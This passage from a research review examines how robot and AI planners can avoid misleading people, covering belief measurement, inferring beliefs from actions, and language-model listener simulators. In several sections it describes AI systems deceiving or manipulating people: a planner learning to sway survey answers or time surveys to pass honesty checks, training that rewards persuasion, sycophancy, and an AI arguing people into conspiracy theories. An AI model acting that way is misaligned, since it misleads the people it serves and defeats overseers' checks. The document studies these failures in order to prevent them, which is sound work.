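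Participants also had to say which side the AI had taken, and they got this wrong in 9.8 per cent of trials. These errors help explain the puzzling finding that people's beliefs moved away from the AI's actual position in 19.3 per cent of trials. Beliefs moved away from the position people thought it had taken in only 12.2 per cent. People who misread the AI moved away from its actual position 75 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for people who read it correctly. Careless clicks alone would not produce such a large difference. The analysis was exploratory, though, and some people may have adjusted their answer about the AI's position to fit what they now believed.

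A planner that checks only whether its own messages are true would miss this gap. It would have approved every reply in the factual task, yet in about one trial in ten the reader thought the AI had taken the opposite side. Neither the amount of detail nor the tone made a detectable difference to how often this happened, so checking the style of the messages would not have helped either. The best predictor was how sure readers were of their own view at the start, with less certain readers misreading the AI more often.

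The result also casts some doubt on replacing an ambiguous lamp with written words, because a planner can't assume that everyone will read even a plain sentence correctly. People would probably misread "this machine is faulty" less often than the study's factual replies, which answered a related question and left readers to work out what followed for the claim. The planner could ask the technician what she took the message to mean, and rephrase it if she misunderstood.

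An anti-deception check has to compare a person's final belief rating with the truth, because a large belief shift is not in itself a sign of deception. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses belief shift to test whether an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics protects people from them. That makes sense when the chatbot has a hidden aim and any movement toward it is harmful. But a tag on a faulty machine should cause a large shift in a technician's belief, while silence might cause a small one and leave the technician with a false belief.

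### Did the belief change, or only the rating?

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether a change in ratings could come from the way researchers measure belief. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, listed the evidence for it, and rated a short statement of the theory written by a language model. Participants then talked to an AI that argued against the theory, and rated the statement again. Average belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100.

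The procedure could have caused some of this drop. Listing evidence can expose gaps in it, which might affect the first rating. And since the statement often included the participant's own evidence, a lower second rating might mean only that she no longer accepted that evidence but still believed the theory. The researchers had some people rate the statement before listing their evidence, and gave others a statement that left the evidence out. Belief fell by 10.3 points among people who rated early and by 13.3 points among those with the shorter statement. Neither figure differed credibly from the original 10.9. But each comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 7 points or more, which is over half the original drop, so the procedure could still have had a smaller effect.

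Another condition in the experiment is evidence that people did not lower their ratings just to please the AI. When the AI called the theory false and tried to persuade people without using facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, although people had just as much reason to be polite. In a second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation but by only 1.4 points after a conversation about an unrelated topic, so rating the same statement twice changes little by itself.

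### Paying for honest answers

People may not think hard about where to put a slider, and some have reasons to shade their answers. A proper scoring rule pays them in a way that makes the honest answer the most profitable one. Suppose the technician's credence that a machine is sound is p, and she reports q. Under the quadratic rule, she receives 1 − (1 − q)² if the machine turns out to be sound and 1 − q² if it turns out to be faulty. Her expected payment is

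p · (1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p) · (1 − q²)

= 1 − p · (1 − p) − (q − p)²

Her report affects only the last term, which reduces her payment unless q equals p.

This works if she cares only about her average payment. A cautious person might report something closer to 50 per cent to make the two possible payments more alike. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, Hossain and Okui (2009) solved this problem in theory by using the formula to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. Her overall chance of winning is then highest if she reports honestly, whatever her attitude to risk.

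Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule by telling students the probability that a randomly selected urn was red and asking them to report it back. Students who saw exactly how each report would affect their chances of winning $8 gave a false answer 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.7 per cent for students who knew only that honesty would give them the best chance of winning. Seeing the incentives also pulled students' false answers toward 50 per cent.

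The payoffs may explain why people shift their reports toward 50 per cent. If the true probability of red is 80 per cent, an honest report gives a 96 per cent chance of the prize when the urn is red and a 36 per cent chance when it is blue. Reporting 70 per cent changes these chances to 91 and 51 per cent. The overall chance of winning falls only from 84 to 83 per cent, and many people seem to prefer the more even pair. Some participants said they stayed at 50 per cent because it guaranteed a 75 per cent chance either way. The *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias toward the centre.

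This bias is dangerous for an anti-deception check because it makes confident false beliefs look milder than they are. The students' false answers were off by about 17 points on average. If a technician with a credence of 0.98 understated it by that much, she would report 0.81 and the robot would pass the check. The robot would also conclude that she expects it to tag 45 per cent of faults, when she expects 95 per cent.

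The bias can also hide differences between people. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier study of competition, which had found that men were more overconfident than women. They found the same difference only when participants did not see the payoffs. An observer set built from biased answers could therefore be too narrow.

Designers might do better to tell people that honesty pays best without showing them the payoff table, or not to pay for accuracy at all. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which complex payment rules did not always produce better data than simply asking. Scoring rules also require someone to find out the truth to calculate the payment.

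### Freezing the task to ask questions

Ratings taken after a task can miss false beliefs that people held during it. Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators measure beliefs partway through a task, often with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Situation awareness means knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley, who invented SAGAT, explains the procedure in *Direct Measurement of Situation Awareness in Simulations of Dynamic Systems*. A simulator stops at a random moment, the displays go blank, and the operator answers questions about the current situation. The experimenter then compares each answer with the simulator's records.

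Interruptions might change how people do the task. To test this, Endsley had six former fighter pilots fly 90 simulated missions. In some they expected no stop, in others they expected a stop that never came, and in others the simulator stopped. The numbers of aircraft they shot down and lost did not differ significantly between these conditions, but six pilots is a small sample.

*Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) used SAGAT to test an observer model directly. It analysed data from 30 people who cooked soup with a robot in a computer game, which paused every 30 seconds for two questions. The model predicted people's answers by tracking which objects had come into their view and assuming that they noticed and remembered everything they saw. Even when the robot could see the whole kitchen, the predictions scored only 55 to 75 per cent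 on average against people's answers. Restricting the robot's view made no significant difference, so much of the error probably came from the assumptions about people. Players seemed to have seen the relevant changes but did not always recall them.

The method also works with physical robots. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), people moving around a room with a robot had to stop three times. Each time, the robot paused, a headset display went white, and they answered six questions, including one about where the robot was heading next.

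Critics doubt that recalled answers capture what people know. In *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, de Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018) had 86 people watch six dials for about ten minutes and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. Every 90 seconds the screen went blank and participants wrote down the state of the dials. Their written answers were poor and only weakly related to how well they did the task. Task performance was much more strongly related to how often they had looked at the right dial at the right time, with a correlation of 0.78 across participants. The researchers argue that people act on information they can't consciously recall, and rely on displays to store information. If so, an observer could act on a false belief that she wouldn't report when asked.

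In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) defends SAGAT with data from 243 studies. SAGAT had a sensitivity of 94 per cent, and the review found that it neither relied too much on memory nor disrupted the task. A rival method that asks questions while the task continues was disruptive in 40 per cent of the studies examined. Sensitivity here means detecting differences between conditions, such as two display designs, so a sensitive measure can still be wrong about what one person believes.

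Outside a laboratory, people usually can't stop work to answer questions. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) conclude that robots in real settings would have to assess people's awareness by watching them.

### Answers cover only the questions asked

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), which used SAGAT with people working alongside a robot, notes that fully assessing what someone knows would take a very large number of questions. The usual solution is to draw a random sample from a long list. If there are 100 questions and people answer ten at each stop, any particular false belief has only a 10 per cent chance of coming up at that stop. But the sample still gives a fair estimate of how often people are wrong across the whole list, and the planner can't predict which topics will go unchecked.

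The list reflects its designers' assumptions about what people might have beliefs about. If it has no question about whether the robot has inspected the machine, the designers won't discover that the technician wrongly thinks it has. Training against the list makes this worse, because it penalises false beliefs only on the listed topics. An open question, such as "what do you think happened here?", can reveal beliefs the designers hadn't thought of, but somebody then has to interpret the answer.

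It also matters who answers which question. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that a data collector can change what a model learns by using people's past judgements to decide which items they judge next. This can happen even if everyone answers truthfully and has the same workload as before, and each item gets the same number of judgements. The experiments covered the safety of conversational AI and perceived hazards in videos. A planner that chose whom to question could distort its own honesty score in the same way. Having someone else assign the questions at random prevents this, provided that the people in the sample resemble those the planner will deal with later.

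### Asking can change what people believe

Asking a person what she believes can change her belief, because she may treat the question as evidence. Suppose the technician thinks that the robot asks for her opinion on 60 per cent of faulty machines and 20 per cent of sound ones. When it asks, her credence that the machine is sound falls from 0.70 to 0.44, so the robot measures a belief that its own question has changed.

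Endsley recommends choosing both the questions and the stopping times at random, and including questions that seem unimportant, so that people don't learn from them where to direct their attention. The technician must believe that the choice is random for this to remove the evidence a question gives her. If she suspects that the robot has a reason for asking, she will still infer something from the question.

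Questions can also make people think about something they would otherwise have ignored. This effect may be small. In the study by Costello and colleagues, the first ratings of people who had listed their evidence did not differ significantly from those of people who hadn't. Designers can check for the effect by questioning only some people and comparing them with the rest. But they can't ask the comparison group for its beliefs without spoiling the comparison, so they have to infer beliefs from what people in each group do, which requires a theory of how beliefs lead to actions.

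### Reports arrive after the false belief has formed

A technician who reports that a faulty machine is sound may already have decided not to open it. The planner can still correct her, and some evidence suggests that corrections work. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an AI discussed conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory. Participants then learned that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

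Ending up below the starting point was an improvement here, because about nine in ten of the theories were false. If people's original beliefs had been accurate, the correction would have left them with a new error. To correct someone precisely, a planner therefore has to predict how she will respond to the correction.

To prevent false beliefs, designers can test a plan on a sample of people and discard it if it misleads them. This assumes that later observers will respond as the sample did, which makes the sample a kind of observer model. Like any such model, it can go out of date as people gain experience with the robot.

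### A planner can learn to influence the report

Training on reports rewards whatever improves the reports. The triangle inequality that applied to predicted beliefs also applies to reported ones:

d(B*, T) ≤ d(r, T) + d(r, B*)

Here T is the truth, B* is what the technician believes and r is what she reports. Training reduces the distance between her report and the truth, but it does nothing to keep her report close to her belief. The robot could learn to hint at the correct answer to the survey. If it controls when she is surveyed, it could also learn to wait until she has opened the machine, when her report will be accurate even if she was wrong all day.

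According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users, and studies have found that training on whether users were convinced can make models more persuasive. Rewarding the planner when people's answers match the truth is safer than rewarding agreement. But it still rewards skill at changing people's answers, and if the designers are wrong about the truth, the planner will learn to pass on their mistake.

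People's opinions of the AI are a poor safeguard against deception. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, people the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory rated its arguments as stronger than did people it had argued out of one, and their trust in AI rose more.

Checking only suspicious cases can create its own bias. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) describes how an AI can come to tell people what they already believe, even when nothing rewards agreement, because people examine a report less carefully when it confirms their view. Designers who verify only surprising reports would encourage the same behaviour, so they should also verify some reports chosen at random.

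The best protection is probably to keep some questions out of training. An independent team can ask them at random times, away from the planner, and never use the answers to update the planner. If people do well on the training questions but badly on the held-out questions, the planner has probably learned to influence their answers. The team can't repeatedly use the results to choose between versions of the planner, because that would amount to training on them.

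This audit assumes that people tell the auditors what they believe. If the planner has taught the technician to repeat a phrase she doesn't believe, she may repeat it to the auditors too. They could compare her answers with her choices, for example by seeing whether she opens a machine she says is faulty. But to infer her beliefs from her choices, they would also need to know what she wants, since she might leave a machine closed even though she believes it is faulty, because her shift is about to end.

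## Can the planner learn how people form beliefs by watching them act?

People's actions often depend on what they believe, so a planner could fit an observer model to records of their behaviour without asking them anything. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) developed an early method of this kind, assistive state estimation, in *Assisted Perception*. It is meant for people who misread what they see, such as a pilot who underestimates how far a craft is tilting.

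The user controls a vehicle through a screen, and a software assistant works out the vehicle's true state more accurately than she can. The assistant doesn't know what she is trying to do, so it can't recommend an action. Instead, it changes the display to bring her belief as close as possible to its own. At each step it picks the display õ that minimises

KL( b(s) ‖ b̂(s | õ, earlier history) )

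Here s is the state, b is the assistant's belief about s, b̂ is the belief the assistant predicts the user will have after seeing õ, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because b̂ is an observer model, this is the penalty form of an anti-deception objective, with no task reward and with the assistant's belief used in place of the truth.

The objective has no term for the accuracy of the display. If the user underestimates tilt, the assistant can exaggerate it on the display so that her estimate comes out correct.

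### Fitting the model to past actions

The assistant learns b̂ from records of the user performing tasks, often badly. After each attempt it finds out what the task was, for example by asking her, and computes a near-optimal policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. It then considers a family of belief models with adjustable parameters θ. Each model gives an action a the probability

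P(a | history; θ) = Σ π(a | s) · b_θ(s | history)

where the sum runs over all states (with continuous states it becomes an integral). The assistant keeps the θ that makes the whole record of actions most probable. It is looking for beliefs that would make her mistakes reasonable.

Suppose the factory technician's task is to open every faulty machine and no sound one. Under the formula, the probability that she opens an untagged machine equals her credence that it is faulty. This is 18 per cent if she expects the robot to tag half of all faults, and 2 per cent if she expects it to tag 95 per cent. Out of 50 untagged machines, she would open about nine in the first case and one in the second, so a record of only one or two openings is strong evidence that she expects the higher rate.

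A real technician probably wouldn't choose at random like this. She might open any machine with more than a 10 per cent chance of a fault and leave the rest. Her choices would then show only whether her credence that a machine is sound was above or below 0.9. She would leave every untagged machine closed whether she expected the robot to tag 80 per cent of faults or 95 per cent, so the planner could never learn which she expected by watching her.

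### Four tasks and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people, who each did four tasks. The researchers supplied the observer model for two of the tasks. Participants identified handwritten digits while seeing one row of pixels at a time, and the assistant chose which row to reveal next. They were right 74.2 per cent of the time, compared with 71.7 per cent when the rows appeared in random order.

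Participants also drove a simulated car with a video feed that kept freezing. They could tell that the picture was late but steered as if it were current. When the assistant replaced the frozen frames with predicted ones, people stayed on the road much better. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that they could often tell the car's position rose from 3.50 to 4.75. Their agreement that the picture was sometimes delayed fell from 6.83 to 4.25, although the camera feed froze as often as before. The predicted frames may have improved people's beliefs about the car while making them less aware of what they were looking at. An anti-deception objective would have to cover people's beliefs about both the car and the video.

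In the other two tasks, the assistant had to learn the observer model. In one, participants navigated a small grid using the assistant's messages about nearby objects, some of which were missing from the map the researchers had given them. The assistant learned from people's movements that messages about the missing objects were useless to them, and stopped sending those messages. Participants then reached their goals significantly faster than without help. The researchers had to pool data from several participants because each person's data was too noisy to learn from. Pooling worked because everyone had the same incomplete map, but in ordinary life people have different gaps in their knowledge.

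The last task was a video game in which players fire thrusters to keep a lunar lander level. The assistant could change only the on-screen line that showed the lander's tilt. It used each player's actions to fit a curve relating the displayed tilt to the tilt the player perceived. The curves indicated that players perceived less tilt than the line showed, so the assistant exaggerated the line's tilt by a different amount for each player. The lander's average tilt fell significantly.

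Everyone first played ten games without help, and their performance stayed roughly flat until the help began, when it improved sharply. This is evidence against practice as the main explanation, though practice could explain part of the improvement. A more serious limitation is that nobody measured the players' beliefs, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that something other than more accurate beliefs could have caused the improvement.

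In this game, better flying is weak evidence about what a player believes. The researchers assumed a policy that depends only on which way the lander is leaning, so a player who believes the tilt is 20 degrees should press the same key as one who believes it is 10. A player might also perceive the tilt correctly but react slowly. An exaggerated line would make her react sooner, and she would fly better because of a false belief.

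The researchers could check beliefs only in simulations. In one, a virtual user had to find its way around a house. The assistant raised the typical probability the user gave to its true position from about 18 to 49 per cent, but the researchers had told the assistant exactly how the user formed its beliefs.

### What a wrong correction costs

The lander shows what happens when the learned model is wrong. Suppose the true tilt is 10 degrees and the assistant's model says that the player perceives half of what the screen shows. The assistant displays 20 degrees. The player's belief then depends on the share she really perceives:

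| Share of the displayed tilt she perceives | Belief with a truthful display | Belief with the exaggerated display |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5° | 10° |
| 60% | 6° | 12° |
| 67% | 6.7° | 13.3° |
| 80% | 8° | 16° |
| 100% | 10° | 20° |

Call this share k. A truthful display leaves an error of 10 − 10k degrees. For k above one half, the exaggerated display leaves an error of 20k − 10. The exaggeration is better only if

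20k − 10 < 10 − 10k

which means that k must be below two-thirds. (If k is below one half, she underestimates the tilt either way, but by less with the exaggerated display.) A player who sees accurately would have had no error at all with a truthful display. The assistant gives her an error of 10 degrees while predicting an error of zero.

More generally, if the model assumes a share a, the correction helps only if the true share is below 2a / (1 + a). Designers who know only that k is between 0.5 and 1 can do better by planning for the worst case. A display of 13.3 degrees leads to an error of at most 3.3 degrees, compared with up to 5 for the truthful display and up to 10 for the full correction.

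The share can also change. Reddy and colleagues assume that users keep forming beliefs the same way after the assistant starts changing the display, and report that when users do adapt, the adaptation tends to help. That may not last if users discover the exaggeration. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, applied a similar correction to advice. They trained a model on thousands of interactions to predict how far people follow an AI's advice, then used it to overstate the AI's confidence. This made people's final answers more accurate in four tasks with hundreds of participants.

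But people can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI's answers to a visual puzzle were right, using only the confidence it displayed. Over 50 trials with an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55 per cent in the first ten to 87 per cent in the last ten. They received feedback after every trial, and Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder without it.

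Collecting more data might not reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose a player who sees accurately gets the doubled display and learns from her landings to halve the tilt she sees. New records will show her treating 20 degrees on the screen as 10, as the model predicted. The assistant will keep exaggerating, and if someone later turns the assistant off, she will underestimate every tilt.

### Why actions alone do not reveal beliefs

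A technician who leaves a faulty machine closed doesn't necessarily believe it is sound, because she may have other goals, such as finishing her shift. Her action is ambiguous even if she wants to find faults.

Let c be her credence that the machine is sound, and let r be the cost of opening a machine divided by the benefit of catching a fault. She leaves it closed if

1 − c < r

One technician might be 98 per cent sure the machine is sound and willing to open it if the chance of a fault seemed to be at least 10 per cent. Another might be 82 per cent sure but willing to open it only if that chance seemed to be at least 20 per cent. Both leave it closed, but only the first technician's confidence exceeds the robot's limit of 0.9.

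Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a "planner", which is everything that turns her wants into behaviour, including her biases and false beliefs. (This planner is part of the person, not an AI system.) Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

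They show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. A person who pursues her goals fairly sensibly behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goals and always plans against them, and the second description is hardly longer than the first. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that she wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Watching her in more situations doesn't necessarily help. They conclude that any method needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which observation cannot supply.

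Assistive state estimation assumes that the user reports her task accurately and acts almost optimally given her beliefs. It also assumes that her way of forming beliefs stays the same over time and belongs to a family the designers chose in advance. The method therefore treats any behaviour that the stated task doesn't explain as evidence about her beliefs.

When an assumption fails, the fitted model can overstate or understate the person's confidence. Suppose the technician says her task is to find faults, but also leaves machines closed near the end of her shift. The model will overstate how sure she is that they are sound, and the robot will tag more than necessary. If she instead opens many machines out of thoroughness, although she is nearly certain they are sound, the model will understate her confidence. The robot will then leave faults untagged and mislead her.

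Lang and colleagues used a known belief model to infer an evaluator's values from her choices, while assistive state estimation uses known goals to infer beliefs. Each method requires what the other infers, and choices alone determine neither beliefs nor values, so designers who want to learn both need another source of information about one of them.

### Later methods and what they assume

The closest recent successor is *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025), which attributes odd behaviour to poor memory. Its simulated users see an object at the bottom of a T-shaped maze and must remember it to choose the correct arm at the top. At each step, they have a fixed chance of forgetting each sighting. A user with perfect memory goes straight to the goal, while one with a 70 per cent chance of forgetting goes back to check the object.

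The algorithm tracks many guesses about a user's rate of forgetting and current memories, and gives more weight to those that make her latest move likely. After 45 steps, its average error in estimating the rate had fallen by 90 per cent. The identification problem still appeared along the way. In one run, for example, the algorithm could not for a while distinguish the true rate of 40 per cent from 60 per cent, because the two produce similar moves.

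Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that gave no help to users with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful users which way to go. Reminders are true, so misjudging a user's memory wastes a message, whereas wrongly exaggerating a tilt line creates a false belief. All the users were simulated. They followed the kind of memory model built into the algorithm, which was also given their goal.

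Economists and computer scientists have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which a sender learns how strongly a receiver reacts to evidence. *Bias Detection via Signaling* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows how to choose signals so that the receiver's actions reveal whether he sticks too closely to his prior. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of this bias for a receiver who moves only a fraction α of the way from his prior to the belief that Bayes' rule gives. The sender varies the strength of the evidence and watches for the point at which the receiver's action changes.

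In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, the receiver's prior is 0.25, he acts once his belief reaches 0.60, and α is 0.7. He therefore acts when the evidence would bring a Bayesian to 0.75. A perfect Bayesian who acts once his belief reaches 0.75 would behave in exactly the same way. They can tell these two receivers apart only because they assume that the sender knows the receiver's payoffs, and so the belief at which he acts.

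An anti-deception planner has to tell the two receivers apart, because the same evidence leaves one with a belief of 0.60 and the other with a belief of 0.75. A sender who only wants to influence the receiver's action needs just the switching point. Results about learning to persuade can therefore look more encouraging than they are for a planner whose objective depends on beliefs.

The receiver may also have evidence that the sender can't see, as when a technician hears a machine rattling. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) gives an algorithm for this case, in which the sender again learns about the hidden source of evidence only through the receiver's actions. The algorithm requires the source to keep working in the same way and to meet some technical conditions.

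A planner can also infer beliefs from what a person could have seen, which doesn't require knowing her goals. Kolb and colleagues had a simulated robot follow a simulated person through a house where most objects had moved since she left. The robot estimated her route and line of sight, and used them to update its record of where she thought each object was. Its estimates were off by about 0.36 metres per object, and it could then tell her about relevant objects she was wrong about. The simulated person noticed everything in view, though, and real people may not. To check such estimates, researchers would need real people's answers about what they are aware of in a realistic home or workplace, which Kolb and colleagues say nobody has yet collected.

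A planner that knows a person's beliefs must still decide which ones to correct. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) stays silent about a false belief until that belief prevents the person from completing her task. If a technician wrongly thinks that a machine is sound and moves on to the next one, this robot would stay silent, but an anti-deception planner would have to intervene.

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review evidence from gambling studies on whether enough data can replace these assumptions about people. With data on 90 pairs of gambles, models by psychologists and economists tended to predict people's choices better than standard machine learning did. With around 10,000 pairs, an unrestricted neural network beat every existing theory, but a model that combined several classic theories did equally well with far less data.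 A planner that works with one technician will have closer to 90 observations than 10,000, so it will probably need a theory of how she thinks. These studies also measured how well models predict choices, and a model can predict choices perfectly while being wrong about beliefs.

### Learning which explanations work

A planner that only has to know which messages help may not need to infer people's beliefs. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* takes this approach to explaining a robot's behaviour. In its example, a warehouse robot carrying a box detours to a station that both recharges batteries and inspects fragile boxes, so a new employee may not understand why the robot went there.

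The method learns a labelling function L from people's judgements. L takes one step of the robot's behaviour and the set M of messages that a person has received, and predicts whether she will find the step understandable (1) or not (0). The robot then chooses the messages that minimise

cost(M) + α · Σ (1 − L(step, M))

The sum counts the steps that would still puzzle her, and α sets the weight of each one. Earlier work looked for explanations that hold across a set of possible models of the person, but here the robot never represents her model.

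The researchers recruited 45 people online, taught them the same basic facts about the warehouse, and showed them eight runs by the robot. Each run after the first came with one of seven messages, in random order, and participants labelled each step of every run. The researchers dropped seven people who found nothing puzzling in the first run, and fitted a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules, to the labels from the other 38. It scored 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests predictions on labels left out of the fitting. The tree predicted that telling people that fragile boxes need inspection at the station would be enough to explain the detour, since they could work out for themselves that this box must be fragile.

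This score applies to people from the same pool watching the same warehouse. The method assumes that the people who supply the labels share the mental model of the person who later needs the explanation. Suppose 60 per cent of the labels come from experienced staff who understand the detour and 40 per cent from new employees who don't. If sending a message has a penalty of 1 and α is 2, silence has an average penalty of 2 · 0.4 = 0.8, so the robot explains nothing. For a new employee, the penalty for silence should have been 2, so the robot should have explained the detour. A tree that predicts the majority label would predict no confusion.

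One proposal is to sort people into groups, learn a separate function for each, and use a new person's reactions to infer her group. This brings back uncertainty about the observer, but only about which group she is in. The method also needs enough labels from every group, and someone unlike any of them will still get the wrong explanation.

Labels may not carry over to new situations either. The robot sometimes slipped in the study, and the tree predicted that people would find this understandable even without an explanation. But few participants saw a slip before a message mentioned that the robot could slip, and slipping never knocked the robot off course. The researchers were unsure whether the result would hold if slips were more frequent or did more damage.

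The main weakness of L for preventing deception is that it predicts whether behaviour makes sense to someone, and behaviour can make sense because of a false belief. If the new employee can't see the battery level, a false message that the battery is low would explain the detour as well as the truth would. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* acknowledges that the method doesn't require messages to be true, and calls the resemblance between generating explanations and generating lies troubling. Designers can restrict the robot to true messages, but the employee may still come up with a wrong explanation herself. If she assumes that the robot went to recharge, she will label the detour as understandable, and the method won't prompt the robot to correct her.

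## Can language models stand in for the human observer?

A designer can ask a language model what a person would believe instead of fitting an observer model to that person's behaviour. This is attractive for conversation, where a message can have far more meanings than a tag or a lamp. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* to train a language model to deceive less. One model plays a speaker, such as a seller, and another plays the listener, such as a buyer. A language model also serves as the observer model by estimating what the listener believes before and after the conversation.

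### A score based on the listener's beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues call their score "belief misalignment". It measures how much further from the truth the listener is at the end of the conversation than at the start, per message from the speaker:

(‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) / n

Here φ is a list with a 1 for each true feature and a 0 for each false one. The listener's estimated beliefs about these features are b₀ at the start and bₙ after the speaker's n messages. The double bars mean the sum of the differences over all features. A positive score means the listener ended up with less accurate beliefs.

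Suppose a house is big, has a backyard and is in a quiet neighbourhood, but has no garage or basement. A buyer who starts out believing it has all five features is wrong about two. If the seller corrects both mistakes in three messages, the score is (0 − 2) / 3, or −0.67.

Subtracting the starting error avoids blaming the speaker for mistakes the listener already had. But because the score adds up all the features, a correction can cancel out a deception. If the seller corrected both mistakes but convinced the buyer there was no backyard, the score would be (1 − 2) / 3, or −0.33, which still looks honest. A constraint that limits belief in each falsehood separately would catch this deception.

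The formal model assumes a "naive" listener, who takes anything the speaker says about a feature to be true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. If ε is 0.05, a buyer with no opinion about the garage becomes 95 per cent sure of what the seller tells her about it. The rule doesn't cover what a listener concludes from silence, and the factory robot misleads the technician by staying silent. In the experiments, the language model that estimates beliefs doesn't have to follow the rule, so the score can reflect omissions. The model playing the listener isn't told to suspect the speaker.

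The experiments used four tasks. A seller persuades a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient on boosting energy, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents negotiate over books, hats and balls. Another example in the paper shows why a score based on beliefs can work better than a search for false statements. A shopper wants a laptop with a touchscreen, and the sales agent praises the "vibrant, responsive panel" of a laptop without a touchscreen. The agent says nothing clearly false, but the shopper comes to believe that the laptop has a touchscreen.

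### What the 77.6 per cent reduction measures

Abdulhai and colleagues used the score as a penalty in reinforcement learning on the housing task. The trained version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, a reported 77.6 per cent reduction in deception. The average task reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which they do not consider a significant sacrifice.

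These scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, but the raw scores for the housing task ran from about −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling mapped this range linearly onto 0 to 1, a conversation that left the buyer's beliefs no better or worse would score 0.67. The standard model's 0.49 would then mean that it usually made the buyer's beliefs more accurate. So the 77.6 per cent cut in the score does not mean that false beliefs fell by the same proportion.

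The evaluation used conversations held out from training but the same score, with a language model again supplying the listener's beliefs. Training reduced the predicted deception, but the evaluation did not test whether human buyers would have ended up with fewer false beliefs.

On the housing task, a larger Llama model scored 0.75 when told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model resist the instruction to lie, and that a model trying to be truthful may add so many caveats that it confuses the listener. Errors in the estimated beliefs could produce the same pattern, which is a reason for caution about the score itself.

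### Recognising deception is different from predicting belief

The paper compared the score with human judgement. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive). Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.788 with their ratings, compared with 0.58 to 0.67 for three measures based only on the speaker's words.

This is good evidence that the score reflects what people mean by deception. But the raters were judging someone else's conversation, and the listener in it was a language model. They could recognise a sales trick without knowing how much, if at all, it would change a real buyer's beliefs.

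Even a perfect correlation would not show that the estimated beliefs were accurate. Suppose three messages leave people with credences of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.98 in a falsehood, and a language model estimates them as 0.72, 0.82 and 0.90. The estimates are perfectly correlated with the actual credences, but each is 0.08 too low. A planner with a limit of 0.9 would therefore approve all three messages, including the one that leaves people almost certain of the falsehood.

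Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that the score can overstate deception if a listener reads too much into a minor cue, and understate it if she is sceptical. They say their setup avoids these problems because its listener is rational. A planner that talks to people can't assume this, so researchers need to test simulated beliefs against people's actual beliefs.

### Simulating particular people

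In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could simulate how 391 people in the United Kingdom changed their views. Participants gave their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their views again. Six language models each simulated every participant from a profile of their demographics, personality traits and familiarity with the topic.

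When the profile also included the person's real starting view, five of the six models showed no significant bias. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average bias, 0.01 points, yet its predictions for individuals were off by 0.82 points on average. Even the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, was off by 0.64 points.

All six models failed when they had to guess people's starting views from the rest of the profile. They predicted too few strong opinions, and the final views they predicted from these guesses were also significantly biased. Removing the demographic and personality information made no consistent difference to the three models tested without it. An anti-deception planner that relies on a simulated listener would therefore do better to ask a person what she already believes than to guess it from her age or occupation.

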